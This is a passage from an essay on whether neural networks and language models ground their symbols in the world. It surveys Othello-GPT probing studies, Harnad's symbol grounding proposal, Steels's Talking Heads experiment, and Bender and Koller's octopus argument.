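Board games are better than language for testing whether a network has built something that was not in its training data. A game has a definite state at every moment, whereas it is hard to say exactly what a model of language ought to represent. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc played early can change colour many times, although the list of moves mentions its square only once.

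Their network, Othello-GPT, was an eight-layer transformer. It received games as lists of squares, such as D6 or E3, and learned to predict the next move. Each of the 60 playable squares was a separate word, with no indication of which squares were neighbours. The input included no board, colours or rules. Li and colleagues trained one version on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

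The version trained on random games made an illegal move its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on a full range of games was still only 0.02%.

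They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes did better but were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes cut the error to 1.7% for the version trained on random games, compared with about 25% for the network with random weights. The trained network therefore seemed to encode the board, but in a complicated form.

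To intervene, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activation vector in small steps until the probe read the opposite colour there. They repeated this at each later layer, which would otherwise have reintroduced information about the original board. If the network used its representation of the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reran 1,000 such tests in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, counting the legal moves that the network missed and the illegal ones that it included. Judged against the altered board, its predictions averaged 2.72 mistakes per test without an intervention and 0.12 with one. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have been recalling a similar game.

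### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues also found that the board was encoded more simply than it had seemed. Earlier probes were trained to classify discs as black or white, and linear probes never got more than 75% of squares right that way. When Nanda and colleagues instead trained a linear probe to classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, it was right on up to 99.6% of squares.

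This is because the players alternate. If the network has directions for "mine" and "yours", a black disc lies along the "mine" direction when Black is about to move and along the "yours" direction one move later, so no single direction represents black. Describing discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the network's task better, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

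This is a model-native distinction, one that a trained model reliably tracks and uses, whether or not people have a concept for it. People do have the concept of "mine", but the researchers had not thought to look for it. The first linear probes failed because they had been trained to find the wrong distinction, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a network does not represent something.

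Distinguishing "mine" from "yours" made intervening much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned "yours" into "mine" by adding one vector to the activations at each layer, and mistakes fell to 0.10 per test. They could also make a disc disappear by adding the vector for "empty", with 0.02 mistakes per test.

From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that the network does not always work out the board before the legal moves. This became more common towards the end, when most of the empty squares are legal moves and a simpler method may be good enough. Interventions on the board still changed the predictions in late games, with only 0.112 mistakes, so the network seems to combine more than one way of finding moves.

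Later researchers have mostly confirmed these results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports, in its summary of earlier work, that a linear representation of the board appears even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

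The most useful check is *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), which compares probes on the original network with a baseline that predicts the board from where players placed discs, without working out which discs changed colour. The linear probe for black and white reaches 74%, which sounds impressive next to random guessing but is worse than this baseline, so it is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for mine and theirs reaches 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

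### Words and their surroundings

The tokens in Othello-GPT's move lists stand for squares on a board, but they are not words. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a model learns to connect words with the situation in which people say them. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on events such as a child taking a book from its mother. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for when it occurs in a note and another for when someone says it. The model therefore started with no more connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech than between "book" and "horse", and it could learn the connection only from the transcripts.

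Wu and colleagues trained models from scratch and tested them on 100 common nouns to see whether they connected written notes with spoken words. For example, after the spoken words "I love this", a model should find the spoken word "book" more likely if the preceding note was about a new book than if it was about a new toy. They measured surprisal, −log P, which is lower when the model gives the word a higher probability. As training continued, surprisal kept falling when the note matched the spoken word but stopped falling early when it did not. How often the note's token and the spoken token had occurred near each other explained much of this difference early in training but less later. Transformers and a newer design called Mamba-2 learned the connection. LSTMs, an older kind of network that compresses everything it has read into a running summary, hardly learned it.

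In a transformer with twelve layers, the connection was strongest in layers 7 to 9. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a few in these layers carried it from the word in the note to the position just before the spoken word. Wu and colleagues switched those heads off. In the last version they tested, about seven heads were involved on average, and surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers left it at 4.76. This is good evidence that the model uses these particular heads to connect the two words.

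But the "surroundings" in this experiment are themselves tokens. A transcriber had looked at the room, decided what mattered and described it in words, much as Winograd had divided SHRDLU's world into blocks. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, the experiment shows relational grounding, which links one representation to another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be seen as a study of how a model binds symbols together.

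They also ran a version with photographs, where this objection is weaker. An image encoder trained only on pictures, without captions, turned each photograph into vectors, and the model learned from conversations about the photographs. For the mismatched cases, an image generator replaced the relevant object. The effect was slightly smaller but remained. Switching off the relevant heads at the end of training raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off randomly chosen heads raised it to 8.11. The model learned to connect a word to something in a picture that nobody had described for it, although people had chosen the photographs and talked about them.

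### Improbable, impossible and nonsensical

A language model trained only on text learns without images, and much of its text is fiction. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models still distinguish what could happen from what could not. They used four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence does not describe anything that could be true in any world.

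Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that the probabilities a language model assigns to sentences do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. These probabilities also depend on other factors, such as which words often appear together. For example, a model can assign a higher probability to "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" than to the same sentence with "traveler", because "scientific research" and "microscope" often appear together, even though a traveller could fund research and a microscope could not.

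Lepori and colleagues examined the internal activations of eleven models. They took pairs of sentences from different categories, such as "impossible" and "improbable", and recorded the activation vector at each sentence's final full stop. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and averaged the differences to get a direction from one category to the other. They then checked which sentence of a new pair lay further along that direction. The new sentences came from other experiments and were often impossible or nonsensical for different reasons than the original ones. Examples included a person about to be born with wings and a laptop that buys a teacher.

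In models with at least two billion weights, these directions matched or beat sentence probabilities, sometimes by a large margin. They also worked on the microscope sentences, for which the probabilities were misleading. They told improbable from impossible, the hardest distinction, with roughly 85% accuracy, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026). In smaller models the results were mixed. As models grew, and as training went on, nonsense separated from the other categories first, and improbable separated from impossible last.

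The directions also matched people's uncertainty. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used a sentence's position along the directions to predict what percentage of people would call the event it described possible. Everyone said that someone could stay awake for five hours, 53% said five days and 5% said five years. The model predicted 94%, 67% and 25%. Predictions based on sentence probability were 59%, 63% and 60%, which hardly distinguish the three cases.

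It is less clear that the models use these directions. When Lepori and colleagues added them to the activations of two models, the generated text became more surprising in the expected order, from improbable to inconceivable. For a sentence beginning "Someone fed the child with a", the direction for "impossible" produced endings such as "new song" and "video game" instead of "spoon". But it also produced "baby" and "snake", and other runs produced fragments and broken formatting. Lepori and colleagues compared the results with text generated without intervention, but not with the effect of an equally large push in a random direction, which might also make text stranger. They call this evidence preliminary, and it is much weaker than the evidence from Othello.

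### Roles and fillers

Harnad exempted networks from the symbol grounding problem because he thought their internal patterns did not break down into parts that could recombine. This claim now looks doubtful for language models. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that the vectors in many networks have this structure, although no one designed it.

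The difficulty is how a list of numbers can record who did what. If the vector for a sentence were the sum of the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector, because the order of addition makes no difference. In 1990 Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, proposed a solution for people who design networks. Each word is a filler with its own vector f, and each position, such as subject or object, is a role with its own vector r. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives a grid of numbers, f ⊗ r, which stands for that word in that position. The whole structure is the sum of the grids, which a final step reshapes into an ordinary vector:

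W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

In the simplest case, let A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be [1, 0] and [0, 1]. The pair CA is 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1], while AC is [1, 3]. In a real network, W stretches and rotates these vectors so much that nobody could see the structure in the numbers.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks learn this scheme on their own. They fitted a formula of this form to a network's activation vectors, replaced those vectors with the formula's, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. For small networks that reverse lists of letters, it did so at least 99.98% of the time when the formula's roles were positions counted from both ends. A formula that recorded only which letters were present did badly.

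The researchers then tested GPT-OSS-20b, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the variable parts of each problem with vectors computed from the formula. Accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks. The formula could easily have failed because its form is simple and fixed, and it did worse with less suitable roles.

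The interventions are more convincing because they changed one part of a structure and left the rest alone. McCoy and colleagues took the model's representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracted "polite" as a description of the object, and added it as a description of the subject. The model then carried out its task as if the sentence had been about polite economists. Replacing the 3 with an 8 in the representation of −2 + 3 × −4 changed the model's answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 types of intervention, the model gave the expected result 90.3% of the time on average.

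McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks combine words and positions systematically or have an unrelated vector for every combination, such as one for "scientist as subject" and another for "scientist as object". They left some combinations out when they trained the formula. The formula still predicted the missing combinations far better than chance in nearly all the small networks, and for the sentences and lists that they gave to seven language models. This would be impossible unless the networks combined words and positions systematically.

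The researchers, however, supplied the roles themselves. For the language model's tasks, they wrote procedures that assigned each token a role such as "adjective modifying the object", then tested whether the vectors fitted those roles. The experiment does not show that the network uses only those roles, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim to explain how it produces such vectors. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies the same idea to Othello-GPT. It treats the square as one concept and its occupant as another, whereas ordinary probes treat every combination of square and disc separately.

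If McCoy and colleagues are right that language models' vectors have parts that recombine and that we can interpret systematically, Harnad's exemption no longer covers these models. His question about where the interpretation comes from then applies to them too. "Inert taxonomy" is no longer a fair description of what they have learned, but a system with a rich internal structure can still be a closed dictionary, in which symbols are defined only by other symbols.

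### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A network can predict well without having an accurate model of whatever produced its data, though these experiments might suggest otherwise. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The transformers almost always proposed turns that a driver could make, and by that standard they seemed to have an accurate map of the city.

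Vafa and colleagues then tested for more than a valid next turn. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same junction, and it should distinguish routes that end at different junctions. The models often failed both tests. The map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that do not exist, some running in impossible directions over other streets. These errors also hurt performance when the researchers forced detours on the models.

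On the same tests, the Othello network trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games did badly, although it usually predicted legal moves. Random games include many positions that good players avoid, so they leave a network fewer shortcuts. Othello-GPT's success may therefore owe a lot to its training on 20 million random games. Lepori and colleagues similarly contrast models' success in simplified worlds with their trouble in more complex ones, and cite Vafa's work for the latter.

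In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets. Its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which it should have learned easily if it had found something like Newton's law of gravitation. But its force predictions implied a law that made no physical sense, and that law changed depending on which solar systems the predictions were for.

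They found a milder version of this in Othello. When they trained models further to reconstruct the board, the models sometimes produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. This does not contradict the earlier interventions, whose success was measured by the network's next moves. If a network only has to predict the next move, distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves helps only when the difference will matter later in the game. Hinton's network had ignored the sex of the person in the question for much the same reason.

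## Do symbols need senses, a body or a community?

Othello-GPT learned to track a board from lists of moves alone, and Hinton's network sorted people who were represented to it only as numbered inputs. Harnad's solution to the grounding problem starts with the senses instead. He proposed that a system should first learn to recognise things, then attach names to them, and then combine the names into statements. Other researchers have since added that symbols need a body that acts on the world, or a community that settles how to use them.

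### How "zebra" gets its meaning

Harnad begins with two things people can do when they see horses. They can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, which he calls discrimination. They can also call each one a horse rather than a mule or a stone, which he calls identification. He argues that these abilities require different representations.

Discrimination requires only iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sensory surfaces, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. Without knowing what either copy shows, a system can lay one over the other and measure how badly they fit.

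Icons are useless for identification, because there are too many of them and they shade into one another. The system has to reduce them to categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from anything it might confuse with horses. A few of these representations may be innate, but evolution could hardly have provided one for every category people would need, so Harnad thinks we learn most of them. He suggested that a neural network could do this by receiving icons with feedback about their names and adjusting its weights until it named them correctly.

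On Harnad's account, neither kind of representation means anything yet. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and a name on its own is still only a label. Meaning requires the system to combine its names into statements about what belongs to which category. Suppose it has learned from experience to recognise horses and to recognise stripes. It can then acquire a new symbol from a description:

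"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

The new symbol "zebra" has no icons or feature detector of its own, but the system can check whether an animal sets off the detectors it already has for horses and stripes. Someone who had never seen a zebra could therefore recognise the first one they met. "Zebra" gets its connection to the animals from the words "horse" and "stripes" in its definition, and Harnad thought that a system could build up the rest of a language the same way. The zebra entry in his Chinese dictionary contains the same two words, and it fails to help the reader only because the reader cannot pick out horses or stripes.

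This arrangement also changes how the symbols behave. We could rename all of MYCIN's symbols without affecting its reasoning, but in Harnad's scheme, what the system does with "horse" depends partly on the detector attached to it. If we moved that detector to "stripes", the system would start to misname animals.

Harnad proposed to judge success by behaviour. A machine passes Alan Turing's test if it can hold a written conversation so well that people can't tell it from a person. Harnad thought this inadequate, because a machine could take the test using symbols alone. In his robotic version, the Total Turing Test, the machine must also recognise and handle the things it talks about as well as a person does. He held that a machine that passed would be grounded in the world. A two-year-old would fail this test but, by Harnad's own account, has probably begun to ground some words, so failing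 it doesn't show that a system has no grounded words.

### The zero semantical commitment condition

Harnad's network needs someone to tell it which animals are horses. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi thought that this made his solution fail. They reviewed eight proposals, including his, and rejected all of them for breaking the "zero semantical commitment condition", which requires that a system start with no built-in meanings and receive none from anyone who already understands them. The system may have sensors, memory and ways of learning, as long as none of these brings meaning with it. A solution that breaks the condition assumes part of what it is supposed to explain.

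Taddeo and Floridi apply the condition to Harnad's scheme by imagining a robot called PERC, which has a video camera and forms icons from what it records. They ask where it could get a category such as "quadruped animal". If its network learns from corrections, somebody chose the training pictures and already knew which animals were quadrupeds. If it learns without corrections, by finding structure in the pictures, it still needs biases that its designers built in, and somebody has to check whether the resulting groups make sense.

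They make the same complaint about a simulation by Harnad and his colleagues. A small network with a simulated retina of 49 units learned to sort circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and then to name them. It then learned words such as "symmetric" by combining them with names it already had, much as in the zebra example. But a teacher who knew the right answers had supervised the sorting.

Taddeo and Floridi are right about where the network's categories came from, but the condition may be too strict. Children are born with biases about what to notice, and they learn "horse" from parents who already know what horses are. Although the condition permits "educational" resources, it is hard to see why it should then allow a parent's corrections but not an engineer's. Müller (2013) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that nothing can meet the condition, not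 even the action-based solution that Taddeo and Floridi proposed in 2007.

Needing a teacher is also different from needing an interpreter. MYCIN needed a physician to connect its symbols to the patient at every consultation, whereas a trained network keeps responding to horses after training ends. Checking a trained network's categories does not create them, since Othello-GPT separated "mine" from "yours" before any researcher looked for that distinction.

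One part of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose every horse in the training pictures is white, and the network later gives the same response to a white cow. We call this a mistake because the teacher meant "horse" and not "white". Taddeo and Floridi ask what could make four-leggedness relevant and whiteness irrelevant, apart from somebody's prior grasp of the category. Harnad's account of how the network learns does not explain this.

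### Two cameras and a whiteboard

The AI researcher Luc Steels tried to do without the teacher. In the summer of 1999, his team set up pairs of steerable cameras in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris, each pair facing a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it. The players were programs, which Steels calls agents. Two of them at a time took control of a pair of cameras, played a game, and made way for others. They could also travel between the cities over the internet. Steels (2015), in *The Talking Heads experiment*, describes how each game worked:

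1. The speaker turns its camera to part of the board, directs the hearer's attention there, and secretly chooses one shape.
2. It looks for a category that fits this shape and nothing else in view, such as being on the left.
3. It transmits its word for that category. If it has none, it can make one up from random syllables.
4. The hearer finds the shape that best fits its own understanding of the word, and points by turning its camera towards it.
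5. If the hearer is right, both agents strengthen their link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If the hearer is wrong, they weaken the link they used, the speaker points to the correct shape, and the hearer guesses what the word might have meant.

The agents started without any categories. They had measurements of each shape, such as its position, area and colour. They could divide the range of any measurement in half, then divide the halves again when they needed finer distinctions. Divisions that did not help them in the games disappeared. "Left", for example, came to be a horizontal position below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

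The agents came to share a vocabulary without anyone coordinating it. When a word happened to succeed in a few games, the agents that had used it gave it more weight and used it more often. Other agents then learned it, so it succeeded more often still. The agents used more than two dozen words for "left" before "wogglesplat" became dominant. Steels compares this process to ants settling on a single path to food.

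Over four months, a population that grew to just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games. In the first 200,000 games, they usually succeeded 70 to 80% of the time. Scenes could have as few as two shapes, so a hearer guessing at random could have been right up to half the time. The agents accumulated about 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but eight words, four for positions and four for colours or brightness, made up about 80% of use.

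The public could teach words to the agents over the internet, and some of the most successful words, such as "down" and "rouge", plainly came from people. This makes the experiment less pure, but it also produced the best evidence that the agents' words did not depend on human readers for their meaning. Three days after the experiment began, Steels wrote to his colleagues that "green" apparently meant red, and that he was teaching his agents "rouge" instead. An English speaker who relied on the ordinary meaning of "green" would have chosen the wrong shape, because the word's meaning depended on how the agents used it.

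How the agents used words depended in turn on the shapes they encountered. For a long time "bozopite" could mean either "large" or "wide", because both meanings usually picked out the same shape. When the agents met scenes where the two meanings picked out different shapes, they settled on "large". The connection between the words and the board was also easy to disturb. When the team repeated the experiment in London in 2000, underground trains shook the gallery and shifted the cameras. Agents pointed in the wrong directions and learned from the resulting mistakes, which sometimes made their vocabulary chaotic.

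### Had Steels solved the problem?

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, argued that experiments like these had solved the problem, though he agreed that earlier work with robots had not. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could carry out an order to go into the next room and approach a big pyramid, but its designers had programmed what counted as big and as a pyramid. Robots that learn from labelled examples are an improvement, he wrote, but people still choose the examples and supply the language, so the meaning comes from people.

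Steels's main example was a later game in which 20 agents named colour samples. When an agent could not distinguish the chosen sample from the others, it created a new colour category around that sample and adjusted the category's boundaries as it played. The agents developed the categories and the words themselves, and eventually succeeded almost every time. Steels took that success as the objective test of his claim, because agents without suitable meanings and shared words could only have guessed.

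But Steels designed the game. He decided that his agents would cooperate, take turns and attend to the same samples, and that a game would succeed when the hearer pointed to the sample the speaker had chosen. Taddeo and Floridi had already raised this objection against an earlier learning system, CLARION, whose programmers had decided its tasks, goals, rewards and punishments. By Steels's own definition, something is meaningful if it is important in some way, such as for survival or for keeping a job, and colours were important to his agents only because he had given them a game in which colours mattered. Müller therefore asks what part a system's goals should play in stating the grounding problem. Some philosophers think that only a being that has to keep itself alive has goals of its own.

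The objection is fair, but it concerns why the agents drew distinctions at all. Given the game, their own play determined that "kazozo" would pick out green shapes, and nobody had to interpret the word. Steels left the choice of words and categories to the agents, whereas MYCIN's developers and Harnad's teacher made those choices themselves.

Steels's claim has a more serious weakness by Harnad's standard, which requires names to combine into statements. Most of the Talking Heads' words were labels for single categories. An agent could say that a shape was on the left, but it could not learn what a zebra was from a definition. Steels's group later worked on grammar. *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a review article, identifies the step from labelling things to relating symbols to one another as the part that needs the most research.

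Harnad would at least have accepted behaviour as the test. Müller (2011), in *The hard and easy grounding problems*, separates the "easy" problem of getting an artificial agent's behaviour to reproduce the function of meaning from the "hard" problem of explaining how physics gives rise to meaning. Success at naming colours is evidence of progress on the easy problem, but it doesn't solve the hard problem, if there is one.

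In the colour game, agents that only practised telling colours apart, without talking to one another, also succeeded, but their categories varied much more from agent to agent. So an agent could connect a category to a colour without a community. Talking to others brought the categories closer together and gave the agents a common word.

It is less clear whether the agents needed bodies, since a camera and some way of pointing were enough for colour words. When Steels presented this work at a workshop, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro pointed out that people could play the colour game sitting round a table. Steels replied that they would still need to see and point, and that a body matters more for words like "left", because when two speakers face each other, one's left is on the other's right.

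### Codes that resemble no human language

The most common words in the Talking Heads experiment are easy to translate, probably because Steels gave the agents measurements that people also have words for. Researchers have since built many simulations in which neural networks receive images and develop their own codes, which are often much less familiar.

In one such study, *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning* (2020), two networks played a similar game by sending strings of integers, and succeeded about 90% of the time in every condition. But further analysis suggested that their messages described low-level visual features of the images and were less abstract than human language. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, explains how this can happen. Two networks that have to tell pictures apart could learn names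 for the animals or objects in them, or just compare the average brightness of a few patches, which might take only two symbols. The game rewards both methods equally. The survey also describes networks that developed their longest messages for the most frequent inputs, whereas people tend to use short words for common things.

If two networks succeed in the game with photographs of dogs and cats, translating one of their signals as "dog" would be one of McDermott's wishful mnemonics. The signal could be reliably connected to something in the photographs, but we could not tell from a high score what that is.

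Even these simulations depend on human design. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained two agents that had seven tokens and no language. Each agent could observe only its own state but needed to know its partner's, and its messages came to be mainly about itself. Wu and Xiao describe the agents' exposure to human language as minimal but not zero, because people who already had a language designed the environment, the agents and the reward. If such design counts as exposure, no artificial agent could satisfy Taddeo and Floridi's condition.

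### Language models and borrowed grounding

Language models have made Harnad's two versions of the Turing Test come apart. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite a 2025 experiment in which language models passed the written test, and they conclude that a system can predict language extremely well without any grounding. Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, calls this cheating. In his view, the models draw on an enormous database of text from "grounded human heads" and have no grounding of their own. (The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a similar conclusion by imagining an octopus that learns language only by eavesdropping.)

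Harnad now distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. People ground some words directly, by trial and error, as they find out which things they can eat or ride. They ground others indirectly, from definitions that use words they have already grounded, as in the zebra example. Research on dictionaries suggests that a reader may need to ground only about 1,000 content words directly to be able to learn all the others through definitions. Most of these are among the words that children learn earliest. Harnad says a language model has not grounded even these. It can still explain a new word to a person, as a dictionary can, because only the person needs to have grounded the words in the explanation.

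His requirements have become stricter. In 1990 he wrote that motor skills were probably as important as perception, but he concentrated on the senses. He now says that the capacity to act on things is critical, so a language model with a camera would not qualify.

The charge of cheating weakens the argument that a model's words must be grounded because it converses well. A model that has learned from billions of human sentences could converse well without doing what people do to give words meaning. But its words could still be connected to the world. The small size of the dictionary set suggests that once some words are grounded, language can ground many more. Harnad also claims that only sensorimotor experience can ground the first words. This doesn't follow from the structure of dictionaries, and it is the claim his opponents reject.

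### Is a body necessary, or enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a body and extra senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They argue that neither is necessary because people often refer to things they know only indirectly, such as quarks and ancient cities, which most of us have learned about from books, diagrams and other people's instruments. A language model's connection to the world also runs through other people, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think such a connection can be enough if training favoured internal states because they carried information about the world. On Harnad's distinction, however, a person who reads about quarks already has some directly grounded words, so the example does not show that a reader with none could begin the same way.

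Their case against the view that senses or a body are enough for grounding is stronger. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels. Engineers can also use a language model in a robot to translate requests into commands for a separate controller. The language model does not gain a new ability to refer to cups merely because another part of the robot can pick one up. This counts against Fodor's suggestion that symbols need only a connection to peripheral devices.

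Cojocariu makes a related point about a cat hunting a mouse. The cat follows the mouse's position, speed and path, and organises its whole body around the chase. It is closely connected to the mouse, but it has no words to ground. Some philosophers hold that minds without language are directed at the world but have no content that could be true or false. If they are right, acting skilfully on things does not by itself produce the kind of meaning Harnad wanted to explain.

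Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post, objected that they had considered senses and bodies separately and left out the feedback between them, which even the simplest insect has. This is a good objection to the argument about sufficiency, because even if neither a camera alone nor an arm controlled by another program is enough, a system might still gain something from learning to use both together.

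Ma and Narayanan take a position between the two sides, arguing that intelligence needs grounding but that the environment doesn't have to be physical. They say intelligence requires motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and they think all of these except prediction need grounding. To have a goal, for example, a system must rank some states of its environment above others, and symbols alone provide no ranking. To understand causes, it must act and see what changes. They imagine a language model doing this on the internet, where it writes its own tools and tries to earn money by selling software, keeping whichever methods earn the most. A person helps with tasks such as identity checks but contributes no ideas.

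Part of their conclusion follows from their definitions. They define embodiment as presence in physical space and grounding as a connection to any reality outside the symbols, so a program that deals with files and payments can be grounded without being embodied. They also set aside physical intuition as unnecessary for intelligence, which a defender of embodiment would dispute. They concede that AI will probably reach intelligence through bodies first, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build.

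Their example is more useful as an argument about particular words. Harnad requires a system to be able to interact with whatever a word refers to. A software agent can create, rename and delete files, and observe the effects of its actions, including its mistakes. By this criterion, it comes much closer to grounding "file" than "apple", even without a body. Perhaps we should assess grounding word by word rather than for a system as a whole.

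### Learning to see, speak and act together

Robots that learn from vision, language and action together are the most direct way to test Kryszak's objection. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss "vision-language-action" models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Engineers train these models on images, text, readings of the robot's own posture, records of movements and descriptions of tasks. The model chooses the robot's movements itself instead of passing commands to a separate controller. If someone asks the robot to put a cup on a shelf, a state that tracks the cup helps the model choose a movement that gets it there, and training can strengthen the state for that reason.

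According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this connects some of the model's states to cups and shelves in a way that does not depend on what people have written about them. It also brings the model closer to Harnad's direct grounding, which involves learning to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. Harnad would still want the robot to learn by trial and error. A model that learned mainly by copying human-guided movements would owe its success partly to people's understanding of the task. Either way, the training would violate Taddeo and Floridi's condition, because people describe the tasks and decide what counts as completing them.

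These models also learn from text, so a robot that fetches the right cup may not have grounded the word through action. It might have one set of states for talking about cups and another for grasping them. Researchers could test this with the kind of intervention they used on Othello-GPT, by altering the state that the word "cup" produces and seeing whether the robot both describes and reaches for a different object. Even a clear success would cover only words for things that a robot can see or handle. It would tell us little about "debt" or "Tuesday", which the robot would still have to learn from other words.

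## Can text alone connect words to the world?

People take a language model's answers to be about things such as cups, debts and Tuesdays, although early models learned only from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a machine cannot learn what words mean from any amount of text alone. The dispute that followed is mostly about the words a model outputs, and less about its internal states.

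### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people use it to convey. For example, e could be "Open the window!" and i the speaker's wish for a particular window to be open. Understanding means getting from e to i. Training text contains many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn the pairs from it.

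In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions, the octopus cannot build one, since it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. But it has seen B answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", and A might accept the same reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus cannot give any useful advice.

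Bender and Koller used the story to claim that the octopus never learned what the words refer to. They also predicted that its behaviour would reveal this sooner or later, because people keep finding new things to talk about and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They applied both points to language models. When they gave A's plea to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, it suggested punching the bear and running to the store. When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", its five attempts gave seven, six, ten, five and no number. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

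The prediction failed within a few years. By 2023, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, models trained only on text could solve simple maths problems, write short programs and explain new jokes. Today's chatbots can add three and five and give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that chatbots are no longer pure language models, since they also learn from people's feedback and often from images, and that their argument expressly exempted systems with such extra sources. They also allowed that published computer code might give a model some grounding, because it includes tests that pair programs with their expected results. But the exemption doesn't cover the earlier models that learned arithmetic from text.

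One reason the prediction failed is that the octopus had overheard only two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes survival guides and accounts of meeting bears. The amount of text, which Bender and Koller had said was irrelevant, matters a great deal to behaviour, even if it does not matter to meaning. A model also does not have to memorise a reply for every situation. Hinton's network had already shown this on a tiny scale when it answered questions about relatives without having seen those questions in training.

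The claim about meaning could still be true. Searle assumed that the person in his room would answer perfectly, but Bender and Koller hoped to go further by showing that a system without meaning could be detected from its answers. Without that test, the octopus is in the same position as the person in Searle's room, and their case depends on whether text leaves out everything a learner would need. What A and B wrote depended on what they wanted and what was on their islands, so the patterns in their messages might carry some information about both.

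### Does a word need someone who means it?

On Bender and Koller's account, A was fooled because she supplied the meaning of the octopus's replies herself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, say the same about everything a language model prints. Their argument is short:

1. A word has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has intentions of the right kind.
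2. Language models have no intentions of that kind.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

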